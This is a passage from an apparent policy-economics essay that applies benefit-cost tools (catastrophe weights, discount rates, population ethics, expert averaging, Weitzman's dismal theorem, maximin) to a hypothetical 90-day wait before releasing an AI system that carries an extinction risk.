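This adjustment changes the answer more than any other adjustment to the price of a death. Raising the power *a* by 0.1 makes extinction count about seven times as much, but a 10-death accident only 26% more. It would therefore be hard to tell a power of 1.1 from one of 1.2 using evidence from ordinary accidents, even though many policies on extinction would depend on the difference.

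There are less explosive ways to add weight. One formula that Rheinberger and Treich describe adds a multiple of the standard deviation of the number of deaths to the expected number. The standard deviation measures how far the toll is likely to be from its average. If the probability of extinction is p and the population is N, it is:

Standard deviation = N × √(p × (1 − p))

When the risk p falls from 1% to 0.95%, expected American deaths fall by 171,000 and the standard deviation falls by about 850,000. Adding these two reductions makes the benefit of the wait six times as large and lowers the break-even cut to about 1 in 27,000. If the starting risk were 0.03%, the same formula would multiply the benefit of a small cut by about 30, so it gives more weight to disasters that are less likely.

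Posner used a flat premium in one of his calculations. According to Rheinberger and Treich, he valued each life at $28 million to reflect the horror of extinction and multiplied this by a future population of 12 billion, which gave $336 quadrillion. His $600 trillion estimate used a far lower value per life. The $28 million figure is about twice HHS's current VSL, and doubling the value of deaths from extinction halves the break-even cut in extinction risk from 0.022 to 0.011 percentage points.

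HSE uses another kind of weight, expecting the operator of a dangerous plant to pay for a safety measure unless the cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. The withdrawn guidance mentions a suggestion that the cost could be up to ten times the benefit when the risk is close to intolerable. This makes sense when a company's money is weighed against its neighbours' lives, but it is hard to see why it should apply to the 90-day rule, where most of the cost is also deaths.

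### Equal risks make large disasters more likely

The best-known argument against catastrophe aversion comes from Keeney, who proved in 1980 that this aversion conflicts with another widely held view, that a fair policy spreads risk equally.

Suppose two people face risks of death that add up to 20%. If one person bears all the risk, they can't both die. If each has an independent 10% risk, the chance that both die is 10% × 10%, or 1%. Expected deaths are 0.2 either way. The chance that both die is the product of the two risks, which for a given total is largest when the risks are equal. Anyone who always prefers equal risks must therefore prefer the option with the greater chance that both die.

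Keeney's proof assumes that the risks are independent, which is not true of extinction. But avoiding catastrophe can still conflict with equality when risks are not independent. Consider three cases with the same expected number of deaths. In the first, which is extinction, there is a 1% chance that everyone dies. In the second, a lottery picks 1% of the population to die. In the third, everyone knows in advance which 1% will die. Extinction is the most catastrophic case but also the most equal, because everyone has the same chance of dying beforehand and nobody dies while others live.

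Most of the people who would die because of the 90-day wait are already ill. An agency that cared only about spreading risk equally would give those deaths more weight and be less inclined to wait, while one that cared only about avoiding catastrophe would give them less weight and be more inclined to wait. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that a regulator can achieve only one of three goals: the fewest deaths, equal risks or no catastrophes.

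A catastrophe-averse regulator may also choose a policy that raises everyone's risk of death. If a = 1.2 and all deaths are counted together, the regulator would rather give every American an independent 2% risk of death than accept a 1% chance that all of them die, even though this doubles each person's risk. If independent deaths were counted separately, the regulator would accept a risk of up to 51% for each person to avoid the same 1% chance that everyone dies.

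That objection is serious if people care only about their own survival, but they may also care about what happens to others. A parent might accept a higher personal risk to be more confident that her children, or humanity, would continue. Her preference would then be about what is lost when nobody is left, and an agency could value that loss directly. Raising the death toll to a power is a poor substitute, because under that formula the last survivor's death adds hardly more than the death before it.

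Bommier and Zuber proposed a function in 2008 that allows for catastrophe aversion. Let u be 1 for each person who lives and 0 for each who dies, and let ε be a small number that sets the strength of the aversion. When n people survive, the value of the outcome is:

Value = [1 − (1 − ε)^n] ÷ ε

With two people, the survival of exactly one is worth 1. A coin toss that saves both or kills both is worth slightly less, 1 − ε ÷ 2. Each additional survivor adds less than the one before, so losing everyone is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many separate cases. If ε is 1 divided by the population, extinction counts about 1.7 times its death toll, and the break-even cut for the 90-day rule falls from 0.022 to 0.013 percentage points. If ε is five times as large, extinction counts about 30 times its toll. The theory allows for aversion to catastrophes but, as with a, does not determine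 its strength.

Another drawback of the function is that the value of saving one person depends on how many other people are alive, even if the policy doesn't affect those people. Many economists find that hard to accept. In the case of extinction, this dependence is arguably desirable, since the survival of a small group matters more when it is the only one left.

In 1984, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff rejected all formulas based only on the number of deaths. They argued that people react to an accident partly as a warning, so a minor accident with an unfamiliar technology can matter more than a large one with a familiar cause. This argument could justify a high weight on small AI disasters that reveal a wider danger, but not extra weight for extinction, since nobody would be left to heed the warning.

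### Are people averse to catastrophes?

In most experiments, people are not especially averse to catastrophes. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 sets of results from studies of risks to other people's lives. Participants preferred the more catastrophic option in 13 of them and the less catastrophic one in three. The other three had mixed results.

Some researchers have asked people about accidents directly. Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large accidents would have cut expected deaths by 10%. Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground. 20% agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident are worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67%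 thought the separate accidents were worse.

In other studies, participants chose between a sure loss of life and a gamble. Fischhoff varied the possible number of deaths between 100 and 100,000, and at least 70% of participants chose the gamble every time. They preferred a chance that nobody would die, even though many more might.

The answers depend heavily on wording. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When people were told how many would be saved, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% when they were told how many would die. Druckman later repeated the question giving both numbers, and 43% chose the certain option, which suggests no strong preference either way.

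Keller and Sarin asked 53 people to divide a scarce serum among 100 islanders. An equal division gave everyone a 10% risk of death, while an unequal one gave half of them 5% and the other half 15%. All but one participant chose the equal division, which is technically more catastrophic because the number of deaths varies more. But the difference is tiny, with a standard deviation of 3.00 instead of 2.96, and the expected number of deaths is 10 in both cases. Participants almost always chose the option they considered fairer. The study is therefore good evidence that people want to share risk equally, but very weak evidence about their attitudes to catastrophes.

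Fairness may also explain other results, since a guaranteed loss means that somebody will die. Hammerton and colleagues found that 100 of 118 people would sacrifice one anonymous person to save 99 others, instead of giving each of the 100 a 1% risk. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 chose to share the risk. Another explanation is psychological numbing, in which each additional death affects people less as the total rises. If numbing is the cause, an agency has little reason to follow people's answers, because they reflect a failure to grasp large numbers. It has more reason to follow them if they reflect a preference for fairness.

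Friedl and colleagues found a similar pattern in experiments with real money. People would pay more to insure against losses that struck them alone than against losses that struck others at the same time. Losing money together may be easier to bear, but the participants all survived and could compare their losses, which would be impossible after extinction.

Government officials seem more averse to catastrophes than the public. Hubert and colleagues asked 22 senior French administrators to compare accidents that kill 10, 100 and 1,000 people, and their answers implied strong aversion to larger accidents. The administrators were responsible for local safety, so they may also have been thinking about blame. In a Swedish study of traffic safety, members of the public preferred to prevent frequent accidents with one death each. About 40% of the administrators in that study shared this preference,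 another 40% preferred to prevent large accidents, and the rest had no preference.

Most of these studies involve fewer than 1,000 deaths. Rheinberger's study of road accidents estimated a power of 0.84, which implies that people give each death less weight when more people die together. If an agency applied that power to extinction, a 90-day wait would have to cut the risk by at least 1 in 1,200. But the accidents in one of his experiments killed between one and six people a year, and his data don't support extending the curve to 342 million deaths. Sunstein's study included possible death tolls of up to 200 million and also found that people did not favour preventing the largest disaster. He attributes this to neglect of unlikely dangers.

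The closest comparison with AI may be Itaoka and colleagues' study of electricity generation, which did find catastrophe aversion. They asked people what they would pay to reduce deaths from fossil fuels and from a possible nuclear accident. Nuclear power, like advanced AI, is an unfamiliar danger that individuals can't control, and people dread it more than traffic. However, participants responded to the number of people an accident would kill and largely ignored its probability. An agency therefore can't use their answers to value the 90-day wait, which can change only the probability of a catastrophe.

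## Discounting and people not yet born

The break-even cut of 0.022 percentage points does not account for when people die, and it includes only people alive today. An AI system might take decades to cause extinction, and the loss would include every generation that would have followed. Agencies use a discount rate to account for timing, but they have no similar method for people who would never be born.

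### Where the rates come from

In the 2003 Circular A-4, OMB tells agencies to report results at discount rates of both 3% and 7%. The lower rate is roughly what savers had been earning on long-term government debt after inflation. The higher one is roughly the average pre-tax return on private capital, which society loses when a rule diverts money from business investment. The choice of rate matters a great deal over long periods. The White House's *Valuing the Future* (2024) gives the example of a health programme that prevents cancer, yielding $4,500 of benefits 40 years from now. Those benefits are worth about $300 today at 7%, but about $1,400 at 3%.

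The 2023 revision, since revoked, replaced both rates with a default of 2%. Febrizio, Hay and Xie (2025), in *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, explain that OMB took the average real yield on ten-year Treasury notes from 1993 to 2022, 1.7%, and added 0.3 points when it switched to a different measure of inflation. According to OIRA, the OMB office that reviews regulations, OMB dropped the 7% rate because analysts had better ways to account for lost investment and risk (*Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis*, 2023).

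The 2% rate also declined for distant effects, reaching 1.1% for those in 2164 and later, because future rates are uncertain. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. A dollar in 100 years is then worth either 37 cents today or less than 1 cent. The average is 19 cents, which corresponds to a rate of 1.7%, lower than the 3% average of the two rates. Over longer periods, the corresponding rate moves closer to 1%, because the 5% case contributes almost nothing to the average value.

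Blomquist (2025) reports in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* that most of OMB's nine outside reviewers, including him, favoured a core discount rate of about 3% instead of the new one. They also wanted agencies to test several rates.

The 7% rate is hard to defend for the 90-day rule because it measures what business investment would have earned, while most of the losses on both sides of this comparison are deaths.

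### Britain's lower rate for health

The British government builds its rate from separate parts. In HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026), published in February, the formula is:

Discount rate = pure time preference + catastrophe allowance + γ × growth in consumption

As before, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With a γ of 1, the formula gives 0.5% + 1% + 1 × 2% = 3.5%. The last term accounts for people being richer later, when an extra pound will matter less to them. HM Treasury left this term out for effects on health and life, since an extra year of life doesn't become less valuable to people as they get richer, so the rate for health was 1.5%. Both rates fell for effects more than 30 years away.

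In June 2026, the independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026) recommended a single discount rate of 3% for everything, including health. It proposed that analysts let the value of health grow, by perhaps 2% a year, instead of using a separate rate for health. The government has since cut the main rate to 3% and accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full (University of York, 2026).

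The catastrophe allowance causes a problem when the policy is meant to prevent a catastrophe. HM Treasury describes the 1% allowance as covering risks such as natural disasters, plus a premium for risks that affect the whole economy. It did not mean the whole 1% as a yearly chance of extinction, which would give humanity only a 37% chance of surviving the next century. But Freeman and Groom say the old guidance also included existential risk "in unspecified quantities". An analyst who used that guidance's discount rate to value a cut in extinction risk would be discounting the benefit partly because of extinction risk itself.

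The review suggests a lower rate, 1.5%, for projects that protect society in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics, because their benefits come when people are poorest and an extra pound matters most. AI safety might qualify because it could prevent disasters that leave survivors poorer, but this reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, which leaves no survivors. The proposed rates also fall over time. A benefit 100 years away would count more than four times as much under the disaster rates as under the standard ones.

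### An extinction 20 or 100 years away

Analysts discount a benefit t years away by dividing it by (1 + r)^t, as they do with life-years. Cutting the probability of an immediate extinction by 0.01 percentage points is worth $480 billion to Americans. The table shows what the same cut is worth if extinction would come later, and how large the cut must be to justify the 90-day wait. The table is based on the assumption that the population stays at 342 million, the VSL stays at $14.1 million, and the 76,000 deaths from delay happen now.

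| Discount rate | Value, 20 years away | Break-even cut (points) | Value, 100 years away | Break-even cut (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British health rate, 1.5% and falling | $358 billion | 0.030 | $133 billion | 0.081 |
| 2% | $325 billion | 0.033 | $67 billion | 0.16 |
| 3% | $267 billion | 0.040 | $25 billion | 0.43 |
| 7% | $125 billion | 0.086 | $0.6 billion | 19 |

At a 7% discount rate, preventing an extinction a century away could justify a rule requiring a 90-day wait only if the system was at least 19% likely to cause that extinction. If the extinction is 20 years away, the choice of rate changes this minimum probability by less than a factor of three. Discounting has a smaller effect if the deaths from delay are also years away, as they would be if new treatments spread slowly, because it then reduces the present value of preventing those deaths as well as the extinction.

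Economists discount future lives mainly to treat them consistently with money. At 3%, $14.1 million invested today grows to $25.5 million in 20 years, which would then prevent 1.8 deaths at the same VSL. An agency that discounted costs but not lives would always do better by investing the money and saving more people later, so it would never save anyone. This is a good reason to discount when a government is choosing whether to spend now or later, but a weaker one here, because invested money cannot bring people back after an extinction.

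The philosopher Parfit and the economist Cowen objected to pure time preference, which means discounting well-being merely because it comes later. They pointed out that at a rate of 5%, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. Many economists share the objection but still discount money, because future people will probably be richer. For effects more than 50 years away, HM Treasury asked analysts to repeat their calculations without pure time preference while still discounting for rising wealth. This raises the value of a benefit 100 years away by about half.

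### When the VSL grows with income

The table leaves out a large offset. HHS expects its VSL to rise by 1.117% a year with earnings. If that continued, the VSL would be about $17.6 million in 20 years and $43 million in 100. If the VSL grows at a rate g, the discount rate that matters for lives is:

Net rate = (1 + r) ÷ (1 + g) − 1

A 3% discount rate becomes a net rate of about 1.9%. The break-even cut falls from 0.040 to 0.032 points for an extinction 20 years away, and from 0.43 to 0.14 points for an extinction 100 years away.

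The old British health rate was a shortcut to a similar result, since 3.5% minus 2% growth is about 1.5%. Freeman and Groom say that switching to health values that rise over time would make no material difference. But an analyst who used the lower health rate and also raised the VSL every year would count growth twice.

AI could make this mistake much larger. If it raised income growth to 10% a year, as in Jones's model, an agency that let the VSL grow at 10% but kept a 3% discount rate would value preventing a death in 20 years at 3.7 times as much as preventing one today. But faster growth should also raise the discount rate. In the British formula, with γ at 1 and a VSL that rises in line with income, growth cancels out and leaves a net rate of about 1.5% whether the economy grows by 2% or 10%. Freeman and Groom advise against using standard rates for the largest projects, partly because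 those projects may change the economy's growth rate. They recommend a full analysis of the effects on welfare instead.

### Who pays for people not yet born?

In a strict benefit-cost test, the interests of people not yet born count only if someone alive would pay to protect them. Suppose each American would pay $1,410 to cut their own risk of dying in an extinction by 0.01 percentage points, and another $141 so that later generations can exist. The extra $141 makes the benefit of the cut 10% larger and lowers the break-even cut for the 90-day rule from 0.022 to 0.020 percentage points. If people would pay as much for later generations as for themselves, the break-even cut falls to 0.011 points. If they would pay nothing for later generations, the test counts nothing that happens after their own deaths.

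In practice, agencies are more generous than this to people who will exist anyway. If a rule on toxic waste prevents deaths in 2090, many of the people it saves have not been born yet. Analysts assume that these people will value their safety much as people do now, apply a VSL and discount the result. The 2003 Circular A-4 acknowledges that future citizens have no part in today's decisions. It allows agencies to test a lower but positive discount rate when a rule has important effects on later generations.

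The value of a statistical life does not apply to people whose existence depends on the decision, because a person who is never born faces no risk of dying that she could pay to reduce. Neither version of Circular A-4 gives agencies a method for valuing the loss of people who would otherwise have been born. An agency that follows the guidance can count a rule's benefit to a baby born in 2090 if the rule protects her from pollution, but not if she would never have been born without it.

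The distinction is also less clear than it looks. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit pointed out that large policies change when people meet and conceive children, and therefore which children are born. A 90-day wait would alter jobs, travel and medical care across the country. After a century or two, perhaps nobody alive would have been born without it. Agencies avoid this problem by counting whoever is alive in each case, without asking whether they are the same people.

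### Is it a loss if people are never born?

The person-affecting view, which Bostrom adopts, gives no weight to people whose existence depends on the choice. Its main appeal is that a person who is never born misses nothing and has no complaint. It also fits the common belief that couples have no duty to have children, even if the children would be happy. On this view, extinction is still terrible because it kills everyone alive, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss.

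Parfit's point about identity is a serious problem for the view. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste carelessly, and the waste poisons people 300 years later. If the policy also changed who was born, the victims would not have existed without it, so on a strict reading the policy was worse for nobody. Most people still think it was wrong. A second problem is that almost everyone agrees it would be bad to create a child whose life would be nothing but pain. If a bad life counts against creating someone, defenders of the view have to explain why a good life doesn't count in favour.

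The total view avoids both problems. It ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, including people who exist in only some of the outcomes. Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war, because only the second war ends a history that might last for a very long time. He thought most people would see the greater difference between peace and the 99% war. The total view explains why the difference between the wars is so large, since each future life that would have been worth living adds to the loss.

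Parfit nevertheless rejected the total view. It implies that a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living would be better than ten billion people with excellent lives. He called this the "repugnant conclusion". Some philosophers accept it, partly because every known alternative also has implications that are hard to believe. For a regulator, the more pressing objection is that the total view can require almost unlimited sacrifices from people alive today if the future may be very long.

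Many people would prefer a compromise in which adding people to the world is neither good nor bad. Broome argues in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that this position is inconsistent. Suppose one person could be added, with either a good life or a very good one, without affecting anyone else. If adding her is neutral, both resulting worlds are exactly as good as the world without her, so they are as good as each other. But the world where she has the very good life is better for her and worse for nobody, so the two can't be equally good.

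A defender can reply that neutral doesn't mean equally good, and that perhaps the worlds with and without her cannot be ranked. Broome answers that this kind of neutrality is "greedy", because it can cancel out real gains and losses. In the example, the 90-day wait leads to 76,000 deaths but makes it more likely that later generations will exist. If worlds with and without those generations cannot be ranked, an agency may be unable to say whether the wait is better or worse overall, even when it is clearly better or clearly worse for living people.

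Broome concludes that there must be a particular level of well-being at which adding a person is neutral. Adding a life above that level makes the world better, and adding one below it makes the world worse. This makes comparisons possible again, but someone has to choose the level. A high level reduces the loss from future generations never existing, and can turn it into a gain if most future lives would fall below that level. Others would keep the neutral position and give up one of Broome's assumptions, such as the assumption that the ranking of two outcomes never depends on which other outcomes are available. They may be right, but an agency needs a consistent ranking to run a benefit-cost test.

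### Adding future generations to the 90-day wait

About 3.6 million Americans are born each year. Suppose births stay at that level for as long as humanity survives, and an agency counts each person who would never be born as one life lost. The new formula is:

Break-even Δp = (k × f × D × d) ÷ (N + B)

Here B is the number of future births, after any discounting. The top line stays the same because waiting has little effect on later generations, who will be born after the system is in use either way.

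At a discount rate of 3%, births in all future years add up to 3.6 million ÷ 0.03, or 120 million. Extinction then counts as 462 million deaths instead of 342 million, and the break-even cut falls from 0.022 to 0.016 percentage points. Counting these births adds only about a third to the loss, because births more than a century away make up just 5% of the discounted total. Letting the VSL grow with income lowers the break-even cut further, to 0.014 percentage points.

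Now suppose the agency doesn't discount, but assumes that some other disaster has a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on climate change for the British government, used the same figure. The chance that humanity is still around after t years is 0.999^t, and the expected number of future births is about 3.6 million ÷ 0.001, or 3.6 billion. The break-even cut falls to 0.0019 percentage points, or about 1 in 52,000.

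The table also shows the results in life-years. A newborn can expect 79 years, or about 30 after discounting at 3%.

| Who counts | Discounting | Break-even cut, by lives | Break-even cut, by life-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 3% | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| People alive today and future births | 3% | 0.016 | 0.007 |
| People alive today | None | 0.022 | 0.008 |
| People alive today and future births | None, with a 0.1% yearly hazard | 0.0019 | 0.0004 |

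Counting life-years makes a bigger difference here than before, because everyone not yet born has a whole life to lose. Someone sceptical of the total view could give these lives less weight. If a person who is never born counts as half a death, the last figure for lives rises from 0.0019 to 0.0035.

The yearly hazard acts as a discount rate, as mortality did for long lives. At a hazard of 0.01%, expected births rise to 36 billion and the break-even cut falls to 0.0002 points. With no hazard and no discounting, expected births are infinite, and any reduction in risk would justify a wait of any length.

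### If the world stays dangerous

Thorstad (2023) argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* that people who think humanity faces a high risk of extinction often overestimate the value of reducing it. If the high risk persists, humanity probably won't last long even if it survives this century.

In his simplest model, each century has the same value v, and humanity has a chance r of dying out in every century, including this one. The expected value of the future is:

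Value of the future = v × (1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 20%, that comes to four centuries. Removing all of this century's risk, while leaving later centuries as dangerous as before, raises the total to v ÷ r, or five centuries, a gain of one century. If r is 1%, the total rises from 99 centuries to 100, which is the same gain. Removing a fraction of this century's risk is worth that fraction of v, whatever r is. One century of human life is very valuable, but it is far less than the astronomical figures people get when they assume survival now secures millions of years.

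If a policy instead removes a fixed number of percentage points of risk, the gain per point is v ÷ r, which is smaller when the background risk r is high. At a background risk of 20% a century, or about 0.22% a year, the expected number of future American births is 1.6 billion. The 90-day wait then breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.0039 percentage points, twice the cut needed at 0.1% a year.

Thorstad's point applies especially to a rule that covers one AI system. Suppose companies release a new system every year, each with a 1% chance of causing extinction. If only one is made safer, the danger from the rest reduces expected future births to about 360 million and raises the break-even cut to 0.011 points. A standing rule that made every system safer would be worth much more per system, because each reduction in risk also protects the lives saved by the others.

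The usual reply is that the danger is temporary. If humanity gets through a few risky decades or centuries, it may become much safer, perhaps because it has grown wiser, settled other planets or built AI that can prevent disasters. If the risk is 20% over the next century but 0.01% a year after that, expected births rise to about 29 billion, and the break-even cut falls to 0.00026 points, a fifteenth of what it would be if the risk never fell. Thorstad accepts that such a fall would restore the high value of reducing risk now, but finds the arguments for expecting one weak. The largest estimates of the future's value therefore depend on the assumption with the least evidence, since nobody can observe the risk in the 23rd century.

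### Resting the case on people alive today

Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that passes the standard benefit-cost test, so governments could act without settling the dispute. They argue that democratic governments could adopt such a policy without asking voters to make extreme sacrifices for the distant future. Thorstad's argument also hardly affects the comparison that counts only people alive today, since most of what they stand to lose falls within the next few decades.

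The decision on the 90-day wait often doesn't depend on whether the agency includes future people. Cutting extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% passes the test on the lives of present Americans alone. If the agency counts lives, a cut of 0.001 percentage points fails even after adding future generations with a 0.1% yearly hazard. Future people change the decision only when the cut is between 0.0019 and 0.022 points. The true effect of a 90-day wait could easily fall in that range, but nobody has measured it.

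People not yet born matter more when an agency decides how long to wait. Suppose, as before, that safety work lowers a 1% risk by 70% a year. An agency that counted only living Americans would stop waiting after a little over two years. Adding future births at a 3% discount rate extends the wait by only about three months. With no discounting and a 0.1% hazard, the agency should wait a little over four years, until the risk is below 0.007%. Waiting the extra two years would cause about 630,000 deaths through delayed treatment and save an expected 230,000 Americans now alive. The rest of the benefit, an expected 2.5 million lives, would go to people not yet born.

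## When the probability of extinction is uncertain

No trial could measure how much a 90-day wait would cut the probability of extinction, but OMB's Circular A-4 gives agencies instructions for handling uncertain numbers. For the largest rules, it requires a formal analysis that includes probability distributions of the benefits and costs, with a central estimate and upper and lower bounds. For smaller rules, analysts can use sensitivity tests, in which they change one assumption at a time and see whether the answer changes. If scientists disagree too much to support a single distribution, analysts should describe the results under several plausible scenarios.

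OMB's instructions work best when there are some data to start from. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) describes catastrophes with unknown probabilities as a "major blind spot" of cost-benefit analysis. Decision theorists have no agreed way to analyse such catastrophes, though they have made progress since OMB wrote its guidance.

### Break-even analysis for the 90-day wait

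In a break-even analysis of the 90-day wait, the analyst would report only the required cut of 0.022 percentage points. The head of the agency then has to judge whether three months of safety testing could achieve that. It helps to state the answer as a share of the risk:

| Chance that the system causes extinction | Share of that risk the wait must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22% |
| 1% | 2.2% |
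| 0.1% | 22% |
| 0.022% | All of it |

An official who puts the risk at 1% only has to decide whether the wait would prevent about one in 45 of the possible disasters. That is easier to discuss with engineers than a drop in risk from 1% to 0.978%.

Sunstein, who once ran the office that reviews federal regulations, is a leading advocate of break-even analysis. According to *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, OMB strongly recommends the method, but Sunstein's enthusiasm for it goes beyond official policy. He suggests using known values to set limits on an unknown one. For example, the VSL could serve as an upper limit on the value of preventing a nonfatal injury.

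The reduction in risk from the 90-day wait is only known to lie between zero and the system's whole risk. If the break-even figure is also in that range, as it is for any risk above 0.022%, the method doesn't settle the decision. It also adds a second unknown, because the break-even figure depends on the share of deaths that the system would prevent. The official still has to judge both, but the method makes those judgements explicit.

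### When experts disagree by orders of magnitude

An official who doesn't trust her own judgement could ask experts and average their answers. Suppose three experts agree that a 90-day wait would remove 5% of the system's risk but disagree about how large the risk is.

| Expert | Risk of extinction | Cut from waiting (points) | Net American lives saved by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01% | 0.0005 | −74,000 |
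| B | 0.1% | 0.005 | −59,000 |
| C | 10% | 0.5 | 1.63 million |
| Average | 3.4% | 0.17 | 500,000 |

Two of the three estimates imply that waiting would lose more lives than it saves, yet the average cut is more than seven times the break-even figure. Expert C's estimate accounts for 99% of that average. If A raised her estimate tenfold, the average would barely change, but if C halved his, it would fall by half. Other ways of combining the estimates reverse the decision, because they give cuts below the break-even figure. The median is 0.005 points, and the geometric mean (the cube root of the three estimates' product) is 0.011 points.

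The ordinary average is nevertheless the right one for an agency that wants to minimise expected deaths and thinks each expert is equally likely to be right. Releasing the system at once if C is right is a far worse mistake than waiting if A or B is right, and the median ignores the size of that mistake.

The weak point is the equal weighting, which gives C's view a weight of one-third on a panel of three, whether or not he has earned it. On a panel of 100, one person who believed the wait would cut the risk by 5 points could justify waiting even if the other 99 thought it would achieve nothing. The choice of panel may therefore determine the result. An agency could avoid this by reporting how much weight C's view needs for the wait to pass, which is about 4% if A and B share the rest. It could then ask whether C's arguments and forecasting record justify that weight.

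The highest estimates also dominate the average when experts disagree about how many deaths the system would prevent. If three experts think it would prevent 1%, 10% and 100% of deaths, the average is 37%, and the break-even cut in extinction risk rises to 0.082 percentage points. The wait in the example would still be worthwhile, but it would cut the risk by only twice the break-even amount.

The EPA has faced a milder version of this problem with air pollution. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick 2026) describes how the agency and OMB surveyed experts on the link between fine particles and early death, and used the results in dozens of analyses. When two major studies produced different results, the EPA reported both figures and warned readers not to average them, because nobody knew which was more likely to be right.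 An agency could likewise report the three AI experts' estimates separately, but it would then have to make its decision without a single number.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Averaging assumes that the expected loss is finite. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that for some catastrophes the expected loss may have no limit, or none that an analyst can defend. He called this result the "dismal theorem".

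Weitzman sets today's consumption at 1 and lets C be consumption in the distant future, after any damage from climate change. With γ as before and β as the weight on future well-being, a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is worth this much today:

Value = β × average of C^(−γ)

Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If the analyst knows both, the value is finite:

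Value = β × e^(−γμ + γ²σ² ÷ 2)

In practice, analysts don't know σ, which determines how bad the bad outcomes could be, and have to estimate it from a limited number of observations. Averaging over the possible values of σ turns the bell curve into a Student-t distribution. The two look almost the same in the middle, but the Student-t has "fat tails", meaning that extreme outcomes are much more likely.

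As the disaster gets worse, its probability falls, but the value of an extra unit of consumption to the survivors rises. The theorem depends on which changes faster. With γ at 2, each halving of consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable, so going from 20 halvings to 40 raises its value about a trillionfold. With a fat tail, the same step might make the outcome only a thousand times less likely. The product of probability and value then keeps growing as the disaster gets worse, so the average value is infinite. With more data, this growth begins only at more severe disasters, but no finite amount of data prevents it.

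Weitzman avoids the conclusion that people should pay an infinite amount by setting a floor under consumption at the level where life is no better than death. The floor depends on the ratio of λ to present consumption, where λ is the rate at which society would trade consumption for a lower risk of its own destruction. Martin and Pindyck use the same formula to convert a death into lost consumption, with their value for one life in place of λ.

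An ordinary VSL is roughly 100 times yearly consumption, but Weitzman thinks the value of a whole civilisation is probably much higher. With γ at 2, the share of consumption that people would give up to remove a probability q of total disaster is:

Share = (q × λ) ÷ (1 + q × λ)

Weitzman's own example uses a λ of 1,000 and a risk of 0.5%, which gives 83%. The table shows how much depends on λ.

| λ | Floor (share of today's consumption) | Would pay to remove a 0.5% risk | Would pay to remove a 0.01% risk |
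|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% | 50% |

If λ compares the value of civilisation with one year's consumption, these are shares of a single year's consumption. People who could spread the payment over 40 years would give up 11% of each year's consumption instead of 83% of one year's, which is more in total. According to the theorem, the value of a future unit of consumption grows without limit as λ does, however much data the analyst has, so any finite answer depends on λ, which nobody knows how to estimate.

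Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agrees that the choice of distribution matters but concludes that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the harm from losing consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. He objects that the second condition would have society pay any amount to remove even a minute chance of ruin. Pindyck makes the related criticism that the result is no longer infinite if the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, even for someone with almost nothing. Depending on that limit, people might even pay more to avoid a thin-tailed risk than a fat-tailed one, because a thin-tailed distribution can still put a lot of probability on moderately bad outcomes.

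Both criticisms defeat the infinite result, but Weitzman had anticipated them. He accepted that any limit makes the answer finite, and argued that the answer then depends on which limit is chosen. In a later symposium that included articles by both critics, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was "far more committed to the simple basic ideas" than to the technical details.

The 90-day comparison already limits the loss to the lives of the 342 million Americans now alive, so uncertainty about the probability of extinction can't make it infinite. An agency that values civilisation at ten times the lives of its members would lower the break-even cut from 0.022 to 0.0022 points. The theorem is a bigger problem for an agency that counts future generations without discounting, since the number of people who might be born has no obvious limit.

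Weitzman's paper also suggests a way to tell which dangers deserve this worry, which is to ask how much people know about each one from experience and from general principles. Astronomers can use orbits and past collisions to estimate the risk from asteroids. Genetically modified crops have less of a record, but countless mutations have already gone through natural selection, which gives some reason to doubt that an artificial one would take over. Weitzman included "runaway computer systems" in a list of possible catastrophes comparable to climate change, though his intuition was that climate change was worse. Knowledge about the danger from advanced AI now looks weak on both counts. No past system has been able to end humanity, so there is no record to learn from, and nobody has found a principle that would rule out a future system doing so.

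### Avoiding the worst outcome

If nobody can defend a probability of extinction, an agency could use the maximin rule, which requires no probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls this a poor rule for regulation in general, since people who followed it would give up large benefits to avoid remote dangers. But he thinks it can make sense when officials can't assign probabilities (deep uncertainty), one outcome is catastrophic, and avoiding it doesn't cost too much.

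The 90-day wait doesn't clearly meet the last condition, because it would lead to 76,000 American deaths. A more basic problem is that the wait reduces the chance of extinction without removing it, so extinction is the worst outcome of both options. Under strict maximin, making the worst outcome less likely doesn't count in an option's favour. The rule would slightly favour immediate release, because the worst case with the wait is 76,000 deaths from delay followed by extinction.

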